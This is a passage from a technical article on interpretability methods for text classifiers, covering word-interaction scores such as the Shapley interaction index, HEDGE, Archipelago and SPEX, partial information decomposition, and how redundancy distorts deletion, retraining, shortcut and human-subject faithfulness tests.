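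Words outside the set can also leak information. During training, VIBI shrinks the embeddings of unchosen words but doesn't remove them. When Bang and colleagues set them to zero, the predictor's agreement with the LSTM on film reviews fell from 74.4 to 65.7 per cent, so some of the original agreement had come from words that the explanation didn't show. The lower figure excludes those words, but it still relies on the trained predictor, so it cannot detect whether the choice of words itself encodes the prediction.

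The better check is to give the chosen words to the original classifier, as Chen and colleagues did. The classifier had no part in the selector's training, so it cannot have learned any code the selector uses. "Film" would then fail unless the classifier itself treats the word as positive. Sufficient input subsets pass this check by construction, because they involve no trained selector.

Even when a selector uses no code, it can describe the task instead of the classifier. *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* (2022) trained a selector similar to VIBI on the true labels instead of the classifier's outputs, and reports that the words it found were at least as useful. The paper takes this as evidence that imitating the classifier may be unnecessary. But this is a concern for anyone who wants to explain the classifier, because if its outputs can be replaced with little effect on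 the chosen words, those words may describe only the task.

### Together or separately

We still can't tell from a sufficient set how its words produce the prediction. Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" each add 0.5 to a classifier's output, regardless of the other words in the text. With a threshold of 0.9, the only sufficient set contains both words, and both are necessary. BOTH gives the same result for "not" and "bad", although neither word has any effect alone. With a threshold of 0.4, either word in the additive classifier is sufficient alone and neither is necessary, which is also the result for EITHER.

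The sets show only whether the classifier's output reaches a threshold, not the output values needed to calculate the interaction term. That term would distinguish the cases, since it is 0 for the additive classifier but not for BOTH or EITHER. Backward selection may already have run the classifier on all four versions of the text that the term compares, but it returns only the set.

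## Scoring pairs and groups of words

The interaction term is −1 for EITHER, +1 for BOTH, −2 for EXACTLY ONE, and 0 for a classifier that adds up separate contributions, so a score for the pair can show interactions that the two word scores don't. But the toy classifiers take only two words as input. In a real review, the interaction term for "not" and "bad" depends on which other words are present, and some effects involve three or more words.

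### The Shapley interaction index

Let S be a set of words other than a and b. With the words of S in the text and all the others missing, the interaction term is

Δ(S) = f(S, a and b) − f(S and a) − f(S and b) + f(S).

The Shapley interaction index of a and b is an average of this term over every possible S:

I(a, b) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δ(S).

The weights work as they do in the Shapley value. If we treat a and b as one word, the weight of S is the share of all orderings of the text's words in which exactly the words in S come before the pair.

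Suppose a crude classifier gives "good" a positive logit of 2 and "very good" a logit of 3, and "not" reverses the sign, so that "not good" gets −2 and "not very good" gets −3. Without "good", the logit is 0. In the text "not very good", each pair has two possible contexts, with and without the third word, and each context has a weight of ½:

| Pair | Term without the third word | Term with the third word | Index |
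|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −4 | −3 − 0 − 3 + 0 = −6 | −5 |
| very, good | 3 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 1 | −3 − 0 + 2 + 0 = −1 | 0 |
| not, very | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | −3 + 2 − 3 + 2 = −2 | −1 |

"Very" and "good" interact in both contexts, because "very" strengthens the praise when "not" is absent and the criticism when "not" is present. These two effects cancel when averaged, so the index is 0 and hides the interaction, much as the Shapley value hides the words of EXACTLY ONE. For every pair, adding the third word lowers the term by 2, which is the joint effect of all three words. No score for a pair can show that effect separately.

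### Too many groups and too many contexts

A 30-word review has 435 pairs of words, 4,060 groups of three and about a billion groups of any size, a total that doubles with each extra word.

Computing the exact index for even one pair requires the term in all 2²⁸ contexts (about 268 million). Each context takes four model outputs, which makes about a billion in total. The same outputs could be reused for every pair, but a billion runs is still far too many. A practical method therefore has to limit the groups it considers, the contexts it averages over, or both.

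### HEDGE: splitting a text where it holds together least

Words often interact most with their neighbours, so one solution is to consider only unbroken spans of text. A 30-word review has 465 of them. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, use this restriction in a method called HEDGE. It starts with the whole text as one span and repeats three steps until every span is a single word:

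1. For each place where it could cut a span in two, compute the Shapley interaction index of the two parts, treating each span as if it were one word.
2. Make the cut with the lowest index.
3. Score both new spans. A span's score is the classifier's output for the predicted class when it reads only that span, minus its highest output for any other class.

To save time, the index includes only two neighbouring spans, so each possible cut needs at most four contexts and 16 model runs. Trying every cut at every step in a 30-word text would take 435 comparisons and up to 7,000 runs, although many of the runs repeat. The paper describes the computation as proportional to the length of the text. This description fits the scoring step, which needs two runs per cut, better than the search for cuts.

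The printed formula selects the lowest signed index, not the one closest to zero. Two synonyms that support the prediction have a negative index, so HEDGE would separate them before it separated two unrelated words.

A BERT classifier correctly labeled one film review positive, and HEDGE isolated the phrase "not a bad" at the first step. For an LSTM that labeled the same review negative, HEDGE isolated no such phrase, and "bad" counted toward the negative label.

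The main experiment is less informative about groups because it used scores from the bottom of HEDGE's hierarchy, where each span is one word. Chen and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring fifth of the words and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For BERT on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the average fall was 0.479 with HEDGE, 0.464 with leave-one-out and 0.134 with LIME. These results test the scores of single words and don't show whether HEDGE found the right phrases.

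A second experiment moved the words of the highest-scoring span to random places in the sentence. For BERT, the probability of the predicted class fell by 0.124 on the Treebank and 0.103 on IMDB. For the LSTM, it fell by 0.020 and 0.050, slightly more than with spans chosen by ACD, an older hierarchical method (0.015 and 0.038). Moving words changes their order as well as their grouping, so even this experiment tests the interactions only indirectly.

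### Grouping words that are not adjacent

Many interactions are between words that are far apart, especially in tasks that compare two sentences. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*. A classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the decision depends on "has a" in one part of the input and "available" in another, with no short span containing both.

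Their method works in the opposite direction from HEDGE. It starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two groups that interact most, wherever they are. It can use any method of scoring words. If A(g) is the score of group g, the interaction between g and h is

|A(g) − A(g once h is removed)| + |A(h) − A(h once g is removed)|.

With leave-one-out, each of the two differences equals the interaction term with all the other words in place. The measure is therefore twice the absolute value of that term, so it equals 2 for EITHER, 2 for BOTH and 4 for EXACTLY ONE. Because it uses the absolute value, the method merges words related by redundancy, such as "superb" and "wonderful", as readily as words related by synergy, such as "not" and "bad", and the diagram doesn't show which relation joined them.

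The leave-one-out version compares every pair of groups at the first step and then compares each new group with the rest. For 30 words, that makes 841 comparisons, each needing up to three runs of the classifier, though reusing earlier results avoids about half of these runs. The LIME version draws 2,000 samples once. To find a word's score with another group removed, it refits the regression on the samples that lack that group, so merging needs no further runs of the classifier.

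Ju and colleagues tested both versions on BERT with the Treebank and with MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They deleted the top tenth or fifth of the words or replaced them with padding, and averaged the fall in probability over all conditions. Grouping raised the average from 52.5 to 63.6 percentage points for leave-one-out and from 62.5 to 68.5 for LIME. HEDGE reached 54.7. When they allowed the leave-one-out version to merge only adjacent groups, it did worse on both datasets. Even random merging helped slightly on the Treebank, perhaps because a random group in a short sentence often contains words that belong together.

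The two papers report very different figures for LIME. Both tested explanations of a BERT classifier by deleting a fifth of the words from Treebank sentences, and their figures for HEDGE are close, at 0.479 and 0.441. For LIME, the HEDGE paper reports 0.134 and the later paper reports 0.558. The HEDGE paper took its low figure as a sign that LIME cannot fully interpret BERT, but given the later result, a more likely cause is that the two teams ran LIME differently.

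### Archipelago: separating detection from scoring

A pair's interaction term can have the opposite sign from the pair's effect. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower the positive logit by 2, and together they lower it by 3. The interaction term is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1. A display that colours pairs by this number would mark the two negative words as positive.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use "bad" and "awful" to argue that finding an interaction and scoring it are separate jobs. Their method, Archipelago, has one part for each. ArchAttribute scores a group G by showing the classifier only that group, with a neutral token such as "_" in place of every other word:

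score(G) = f(only G) − f(blank text).

This gives "bad, awful" a score of −3. ArchDetect decides which words form a group. It squares the interaction term of each pair in just two contexts, the full text and the blank one, and averages the squares. It keeps the highest-ranking pairs and merges any that share a word, so the groups never overlap.

Squaring prevents the cancellation in "not very good". The two terms for the pair "very" and "good" are 1 and −1, so their average square is 1, whereas their Shapley interaction index is 0. If ArchDetect keeps all three pairs, it merges them into one group, and ArchAttribute gives "not very good" its full effect of −3.

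Scoring every pair of n words in the two contexts takes n² + n + 2 runs of the classifier, or 932 for a 30-word review. Two contexts can miss pairs that interact only when some of the other words are present and others are absent, so the method assumes such pairs are rare. Tsang and colleagues checked this by adding random contexts to the first two, and the list of top pairs soon stabilised.

In the Treebank, people have labelled the sentiment of phrases as well as whole sentences. Among each method's most extreme scores for a BERT classifier, the correlation with these labels was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, 0.737 for integrated gradients summed over the phrase, and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index. The index measures how far a pair departs from the sum of its parts, which nobody would expect to match the sentiment of the phrase, so its low correlation doesn't mean that it failed. Agreement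 with human labels is also only evidence that a method's scores are plausible to people, not that they are faithful to the classifier.

Archipelago identifies when two words belong together and scores their effect as a group, but it doesn't show how they are related. EITHER and BOTH have the same average square, 1, and the same group score, 1. For EXACTLY ONE, the average square is 4 and the group score is 0. Later work also looks for interacting groups, though not always in text. *H-Sets* (2026) searches for them in image classifiers and uses Archipelago as a comparison.

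### Sparse methods for long texts

Checking every pair becomes impractical for a text of 1,000 words, which has 499,500 pairs and about eight trillion groups of five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the groups by assuming that only a few of them matter. They rewrite the classifier's output as a sum over all sets of words T:

f(text) = Σ_T ± F(T),

where the sign is plus if an even number of the words in T are present and minus if an odd number are. The numbers F(T) are the Fourier coefficients of the classifier. For a pair, F(T) is a quarter of the plain average of its interaction term over all contexts. A text of n words has 2ⁿ coefficients, but if nearly all of them are close to zero, a small number of runs may be enough to find the large ones.

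SPEX masks words in chosen patterns. A block of 256 runs gives 256 sums, each of which combines a different batch of coefficients. Some sums will contain only one large coefficient, and SPEX must identify the set of words it belongs to. To do this, it repeats the block with some words switched from present to masked or from masked to present. Switching one word flips the sign of F(T) if the word is in T and has no effect otherwise, so the pattern of flips reveals the words in T. To use fewer runs, SPEX switches many words at once, following an error-correcting code like those used to send messages over noisy channels. After finding one coefficient, SPEX can subtract it from other sums, which may leave only one large coefficient in some of them.

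The number of runs is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log n, which grows slowly with text length but is already roughly 20,000 for 100 words.

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words gave "never" and "fails" positive scores, as if each were praise, while SPEX identified them as a pair. Kang and colleagues also tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT and on two question-answering datasets with Llama 3.2 3B. They used its large coefficients to predict the model's output under random masks. For long inputs, these predictions were up to 20 per cent more accurate than those from word scores.

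Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the cost with a second assumption. They found that when a group has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. Among the largest coefficients in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, more than 80 per cent of the groups obtained by dropping one member were also on the list. ProxySPEX proceeds as follows:

1. Mask random sets of words and run the model on each version.
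2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, which needs no more runs of the model, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the film reviews.

The experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs. ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, but because training the trees takes time, it was only about three times as fast for the small DistilBERT model. It predicted the outputs 15 to 25 per cent more accurately than a linear formula with one coefficient per word. The linear formula's accuracy stopped improving as the number of runs increased.

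EXACTLY ONE violates the second assumption. Its only coefficients are ½ for the empty set and −½ for the pair, so neither word has a coefficient of its own. A decision tree chooses its first split by how much the split reduces the error, and splitting on "not" or "bad" alone does not reduce it. Greedy selection fails for the same reason. The 80 per cent figure suggests that such pure cases were rare in those two tasks, but a method that relies on the assumption is likely to miss them.

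For a text of 100 words, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Groups it can form | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley interaction index | pairs | 10³⁰ |
| HEDGE | unbroken spans | up to 79,000, fewer with reuse |
| Free merging with leave-one-out | any, by successive merging | 29,000, or about half with reuse |
| Free merging with LIME | any, by successive merging | 2,000 |
| Archipelago | any that do not overlap | 10,100 |
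| SPEX | any, including overlapping ones | 20,000 |
| ProxySPEX | any, including overlapping ones | 1,300 to 5,300 |

It is harder to establish whether SPEX finds the right groups. The question-answering dataset HotpotQA lists the sentences that people needed for each answer, and SPEX's groups overlapped well with these lists. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the lists record which sentences matter but not how they combine, so they cannot confirm an interaction. The paper also notes that SPEX was tested on only a handful of datasets.

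### When a negative term is not redundancy

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to a classifier's training images. They call a group synergistic if its joint influence is more than the sum of its parts, and redundant if it is less. By that rule, EXACTLY ONE, with an interaction term of −2, is even more redundant than EITHER. Yet "not" and "bad" cannot replace each other in EXACTLY ONE, and in information theory the same function is the standard example of synergy. The classifications differ because synergy in information theory depends only on how well the output can be predicted from the words, not on whether the output goes up or down.

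Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that several sources carry about a target into parts. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, explain the idea with two letters. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic. If both contain the same plain message, it is redundant. Information that only one letter supplies is unique to it. For two words a and b and an output Y, the parts satisfy

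I(a; Y) = unique to a + redundant

I(b; Y) = unique to b + redundant

I(a and b; Y) = unique to a + unique to b + redundant + synergistic,

where I is mutual information. If a coin toss decides whether each word is present, the toy classifiers give the following values in bits:

| Classifier | Interaction term | I(a; Y) | I(b; Y) | I(a and b; Y) | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
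| EITHER | −1 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| BOTH | +1 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| EXACTLY ONE | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In EXACTLY ONE, neither word carries any information alone, so the whole bit must be synergistic. But the decomposition can't distinguish EITHER from BOTH. Swapping "present" with "absent" for both words and 0 with 1 for the output turns one classifier into the other, and information doesn't depend on how we label the values. The decomposition also averages over all four versions of the text, whereas the shop with the blocked newsletter needs an answer about one email.

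#### How much information is redundant?

The table gives ranges because there are three equations and four unknowns. They fix only the difference between the redundant and synergistic parts,

redundant − synergistic = I(a; Y) + I(b; Y) − I(a and b; Y),

which is −0.189 bits for BOTH. To fix the parts themselves, somebody has to define redundancy, and the definitions disagree. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, compare several of them on BOTH with coin-toss inputs. One gives 0 bits of redundancy, another gives 0.082 and three give 0.311.

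Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Researchers have proposed many properties that a measure of redundancy should have, but no measure can have them all because some contradict each other. Williams and Beer's original measure has a problem in a simple case, where the target is a record of two independent coin tosses. It finds one bit of redundant information in the tosses, although neither toss reveals anything about the other.

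The number of parts also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Westphal and colleagues put it at about 5 × 10²² for nine variables, and even a short review has more than nine words. They use a measure of synergy that takes less computation. For each input, it adds the information that input provides alone to the information all the others provide together without it. It then averages these sums over the inputs and subtracts the average from the total information. For two inputs, the result is the synergistic part minus the redundant part, so this measure again combines both in a single signed number.

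The balance between redundancy and synergy can be zero even when both are large. Suppose each of two sources contains a copy of the same random bit and also a private random bit. The target records the shared bit and whether the two private bits differ. Each source provides one bit of information about the target and the two together provide two, so the balance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The shared bit is redundant because either source reveals it, while the comparison of the private bits is synergistic because it requires both sources.

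### Three numbers instead of one

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that no single signed score can represent unique, redundant and synergistic contributions together. Their theorem concerns one rule with three inputs, where the label is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. A coin toss sets each input to 0 or 1, and the classifier computes the label perfectly. They replace missing inputs with fresh coin tosses and measure the classifier's mistakes by squared error.

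The formula for the Shapley interaction index shows what goes wrong. If any input is missing, the average output is ½. With all three present, it is the actual output f, either 0 or 1. For any pair, the interaction term is therefore

- ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0 without the third input
- f − ½ − ½ + ½ = f − ½ with it.

The index is the average, which is +¼ if the output is 1 and −¼ if it is 0. A reader who relies on the sign would see synergy in one text and redundancy in another, although the same rule applies to both. Other indices, including the Shapley-Taylor index, return 0 for every pair, as if the inputs did not interact.

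This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Aghilar and colleagues state in a remark that they have not proved a universal impossibility, and that the problem arises when all the interaction involves three or more inputs. A score of 0 for each pair is correct in that case, because the entire effect belongs to the group of three. An index that also scores triples, as Shapley-Taylor can, would show the effect in the triple's score.

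Their alternative, Stochastic Hi-Fi, gives each input three numbers. It measures how far the classifier's loss falls when the input joins each possible set of other inputs, with random values in place of whatever is missing. From these falls it calculates

- unique = the smallest fall
- redundant = the fall when no other input is known − the smallest fall
- synergistic = the largest fall − the fall when no other input is known.

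Take a text that contains both words, use squared error as the loss, and let coin tosses replace missing words. Either word of the toy classifiers then gets:

| Classifier | Fall with nothing else known | Fall with the other word known | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | ¼ | 0 | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| BOTH | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | 0 | ¼ |
| EXACTLY ONE | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The three profiles differ, and EXACTLY ONE is purely synergistic. For two words, though, one signed number would have worked as well, since subtracting the first fall from the second gives −¼, +¼ and +½, all with the right sign. Using the loss with random replacements, instead of the output, corrects the sign of EXACTLY ONE. The three separate numbers become useful in longer texts, where a word can be redundant in one context and synergistic in another.

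With two inputs, the redundant and synergistic numbers cannot both be above zero, because the second fall cannot be both smaller and larger than the first. Van Santen and colleagues prove the same for a version of Hi-Fi based on mutual information. This version gives the least redundancy and synergy, and the most unique information, of all the decompositions without negative parts. In the example with the shared bit and the private bits, it would assign one unique bit to each source and no redundancy or synergy.

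An exact profile also takes a lot of computation because it requires testing every set of inputs, with several random replacements for each. Longer texts therefore require sampling. If the sample misses the context in which a word helps least, the word looks more unique than it is.

Aghilar and colleagues tested the method on small artificial datasets, chest X-rays and ten attention heads in the language model GPT-2. On the artificial data, its estimates correlated with the true roles at 0.98 for unique contributions and 0.91 for the synergy of pairs. They tested all 1,024 combinations of the ten GPT-2 heads and found some heads that had little effect alone but strong synergy with others. None of these tests scored the words of a text. A 30-word review has about a million times as many combinations as the ten heads, and the true roles of its words aren't known, so the estimates can't be checked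 against them.

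## How the methods fare in tests, and how redundancy distorts the tests

No one knows the correct score for a word in a real review, so researchers test word scores indirectly. They compare the scores with words that people marked, or delete the high-scoring words and see how the output changes. They also plant shortcuts in the training data, so they know the right answer in advance, and give people tasks to see whether the scores help. Redundant words can distort the results of several of these tests, especially those that delete words.

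### Agreement with words that people mark

In this test, annotators mark the words that justify the label, and a method does well if it ranks those words above the others. The usual measure is average precision. To compute it, one goes down the ranking, records at each marked word the share of words so far that are marked, and averages those shares. If annotators marked "superb" and "wonderful", and a method ranks "superb" first, "film" second and "wonderful" third, the shares are 1/1 at "superb" and 2/3 at "wonderful", so the average precision is 0.83.

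Atanasova and colleagues ran this test with convolutional, LSTM and BERT classifiers on three datasets: sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. The reviews average 835 tokens, and only 199 of them are in the test set. For BERT, the average precision was:

| Score | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
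| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |

Both gradient rows multiply the gradient by the embedding element by element, then reduce the products to one score using either the mean or the L2 norm. The mean ranks words exactly as the dot product does, and it agreed with people much less than the L2 norm did. A random order does well on tweets because annotators marked about half the tokens.

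Atanasova and colleagues also computed the scores for untrained networks with random weights. On film reviews, the gradient norms of trained LSTMs had an average precision of 0.108, and those of untrained LSTMs had 0.106. Both beat a random order, so nearly all of the trained networks' advantage came from their architecture rather than their training. The trained LSTMs did poorly at this task, with an F1 score of 0.57. On sentence pairs, training raised average precision from 0.410 to 0.502.

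Redundancy can also lower a faithful method's score. Annotators marked about 56 tokens per film review. If a classifier uses only the strongest word of praise, a faithful explanation may contain just that word, and this test would penalise it for leaving out the other tokens the annotators marked.

### Deleting words, or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, gave deletion tests two standard measures. Let R be the set of highest-scoring words, and p the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text. Then

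comprehensiveness(R) = p(full text) − p(text without R)

sufficiency(R) = p(full text) − p(R alone).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Both depend on the size of R, so researchers usually try several sizes and average the results. When R is a single word, comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score, so no method can beat leave-one-out on that version of the test. Both measures also require running the classifier on unnatural fragments like those LIME uses.

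Atanasova and colleagues masked the words in order of score, a tenth at a time, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's performance. A good order makes performance fall quickly, so lower is better. For BERT they report:

| Order of masking | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
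| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |

The gradient norm did best on the short texts, but on film reviews it did no better than ranking the words at random. LIME's results varied more than the gradient norm's between five training runs of the same classifier. On sentence pairs, the standard deviation was 10.8 for LIME and 2.2 for the gradient norm.

Leave-one-out's poor result is strange, because the method directly measures the effect of masking a word. Its scores are only valid for the first word masked, and interactions can make them wrong for later words. That might explain why it did little better or worse than random on sentence pairs, but hardly why it did so much worse than random on film reviews. In all nine combinations of network and dataset, every score that used an L2 norm, and so had no sign, beat the four signed scores (LIME, leave-one-out, sampled Shapley values and the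 mean of gradient times input). Such a clean split suggests that the results reflect the test's treatment of signs as well as the quality of the methods.

### How redundancy misleads a deletion test

The toy classifiers show what the two measures miss. Suppose a text contains "film", which the classifier ignores, along with either "superb" and "wonderful" (for EITHER) or "not" and "bad" (for BOTH):

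| Classifier | Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | superb | 0 | 0 |
| EITHER | film | 0 | 1 |
| EITHER | superb, wonderful | 1 | 0 |
| BOTH | not | 1 | 1 |
| BOTH | film | 0 | 1 |
| BOTH | not, bad | 1 | 0 |

Under EITHER, deleting "superb" changes nothing because "wonderful" is still there. Comprehensiveness therefore gives "superb", a correct explanation, a score of 0, the same as the irrelevant word "film". Sufficiency distinguishes the two, but it fails under BOTH, where it gives "not" and "film" the same score of 1.

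The measures can also favour different explanations of the same text. Consider the classifier that adds 1 to the logit if the text contains at least one of "superb", "wonderful" and "brilliant", and 0.1 if it contains "gripping". Measured on the logit, an explanation that lists the three synonyms has a comprehensiveness of 1.0 and a sufficiency of 0.1. One that lists "superb", "gripping" and "film" has a comprehensiveness of only 0.1 but a perfect sufficiency of 0. Comprehensiveness is higher for explanations that list every synonym, so the short sets of words that selection methods look for would score poorly on it.

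Redundancy also makes sufficiency too easy to satisfy. Suppose 20 of a review's 100 words are praise, and any one of the 20 is enough for a positive prediction. Ten words chosen at random would include at least one word of praise about 90 per cent of the time. A sufficiency test on this review could hardly distinguish a good method from a random choice, so results need to be compared with a random baseline.

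### Retraining after each removal

Removal with retraining, which Hooker and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019, avoids the problem of unnatural inputs. For text, the tester masks the highest-scoring words in every training and test text, trains a new classifier on the masked texts, and measures its accuracy. If the highest-scoring words are informative, accuracy should fall further than it does after random masking. The masks themselves should not cause errors, because the new classifier was trained on masked texts.

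However, redundant words in the data can mislead this test even when the original classifier uses only one of them. The earlier classifier relies on "Angeles" and ignores "Los", although the two words always occur together. A correct method gives "Angeles" the highest score, so the tester masks it. The new classifier learns to use "Los" instead, so its accuracy stays the same and the method seems to have failed. An ordinary deletion test would have given the right answer, because the original classifier never learned to use "Los".

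Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) address this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking Allegedly Important Tokens and Retraining*. Their test recomputes the scores after every round:

1. Train a classifier and score the words in every text.
2. Mask a fixed share of the words, starting with the highest scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and use it to score the words that are left.
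4. Repeat from step 2 until no words are left.

In the example, the second classifier relies on "Los", so a correct method now gives "Los" a high score. The next round masks it, and accuracy finally falls. Without recomputing, "Los" would keep its original score of zero and might not be masked until near the end. Recomputing also helps with EITHER, because masking one word raises the other's leave-one-out score.

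Madsen and colleagues compared attention, gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients on eight datasets. They tested the methods on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and on an LSTM with an attention layer. Each method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, so they found no ranking that held in general. They point out that this contradicts earlier evaluations, including some of the work on attention.

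The recursive test also has problems. Only the first round tests the method on the classifier that somebody wanted to explain, and later rounds test it on classifiers trained afterwards. The positions of the masks can also reveal the label. If a method masks praise in positive reviews and complaints in negative ones, those positions may help the next classifier, which would make a good method look worse than it is. Finally, ten rounds with five random seeds require 50 training runs for each method and dataset, which is impractical for a large language model.

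### Planted shortcuts

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know which words the scores should pick out. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, by Bastings and colleagues, tests methods this way, and Ebert and colleagues follow its procedure to modify the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They insert two artificial words at random positions in a sentence, and the pair sets the label regardless of the sentence's meaning. For example, inserting "COMMON" and "CLASS_0" into "worth the effort to watch" changes its label from positive to negative. Other sentences get only one artificial word and keep their label, so the classifier has to learn that both words are necessary. A BERT classifier trained on this data labelled every sentence containing a pair according to the rule.

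Ebert and colleagues report that Bastings and colleagues found the L2 norm of the gradient to be the most faithful score for finding such shortcuts in BERT. They confirmed that the norm was useful by grouping test sentences that had similar high-scoring words. One of the three groups contained all 227 sentences with a planted pair and no others. But BERT's final vector for the classification token, which involves no word scores, separated the sentences equally well, so passing this check is only weak evidence that the scores are useful.

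The film reviews with ratings such as "4 / 10", 245 of the 2,500, were harder. Grouping the reviews by their gradient scores put half of the 245 in one group, where 98 per cent of the reviews had ratings. In most of the rated reviews outside that group, at most one digit was among the top five words. With the classification token's vector, only 12 per cent of the reviews in the best group had ratings, and integrated gradients also did poorly. Since nobody planted this shortcut, we can't tell whether the classifier didn't use the ratings in the missed reviews or the scores failed to show that it did.

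The planted pair works like the toy classifier BOTH, and every method in the earlier table gives the two words in BOTH a positive score. A rule in which either of two inserted words sets the label would be a harder test for leave-one-out and gradients. A method that finds planted pairs could therefore still miss redundant evidence.

### Tasks for people

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested whether explanations help people to do something. They used convolutional networks that classified Amazon reviews by sentiment and abstracts of scientific papers by field, and each explanation listed the top three words or short phrases. In total, 488 people took part in three tasks:

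- **Choosing a network.** People saw which words two networks had relied on in the same text and chose the more reasonable network. One had deliberately worse training, with an F1 score of 0.81 instead of 0.90 on the reviews and 0.85 instead of 0.94 on the abstracts.
- **Guessing a confident prediction.** People saw only the words that supported the prediction and guessed the class.
- **Correcting an uncertain prediction.** People saw the prediction, its probability and the words for and against it, then guessed the true class without seeing the text.

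A confident correct answer scored 1 and a hesitant one 0.5, with the same amounts subtracted for wrong answers. Each cell in the table gives the average for reviews, then for abstracts:

| Explanation | Choosing a network | Guessing a prediction | Correcting a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02, −0.11 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.01 |
| LIME | −0.02, 0.03 | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07, −0.03 | 0.65, 0.53 | 0.05, 0.06 |
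| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07, 0.12 | 0.26, 0.44 | 0.08, 0.17 |

Grad-CAM-Text multiplies each filter's output by its gradient and credits the result to the phrase that activated the filter.

LIME was the best method for helping people guess predictions, but this task doesn't penalise repetition. Three synonyms for "good" make the class easy to guess, even if the reader learns nothing about the rest of the review. LIME did not help people choose between networks. On the Amazon reviews, no method differed significantly from random words, and people's answers to the same question hardly agreed.

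The networks had misclassified half of the texts, so people who always accepted the prediction would score about zero on the correction task. On Amazon reviews with LIME's words, people averaged 0.50 when the network was right and −0.45 when it was wrong. With random words, they averaged 0.53 and −0.43, so LIME's words had little effect on how much people trusted the prediction.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME finds good evidence both for and against a label and leaves people undecided, particularly because it shows single words without their context. One review began "OK but not what I wanted". LIME's evidence against a positive label was "not", "else" and "someone", whereas Grad-CAM-Text's included the phrase "not what I wanted".

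### Large language models in 2026

The comparisons above used BERT or older networks. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tested attention and gradient scores on open language models that were asked to classify texts. The models were Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, one test removed tokens in order of score, 5 per cent at a time, and measured how often the prediction changed. A good order changes it often. The reverse test began with no text and added tokens, so a good order leaves few predictions changed. The table gives averages over all the steps for film reviews from IMDb and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage:

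| Order of tokens | Reviews, removing (higher is better) | Reviews, adding (lower is better) | Questions, removing (higher is better) | Questions, adding (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.229 | 0.209 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.189 |
| Gradient | 0.168 | 0.136 | 0.296 | 0.100 |
| Gradient × input | 0.193 | 0.129 | 0.296 | 0.101 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.128 | 0.285 | 0.114 |

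Attention did best on reviews and gradients did best on questions, and the same reversal appeared with Mistral. On reviews, plain gradients and integrated gradients beat a random order when adding tokens but not when removing them. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because one or two words of praise are enough to restore a positive prediction, but a method has to find nearly all the praise to change the prediction by removing words.

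#### Controlling how much text stays

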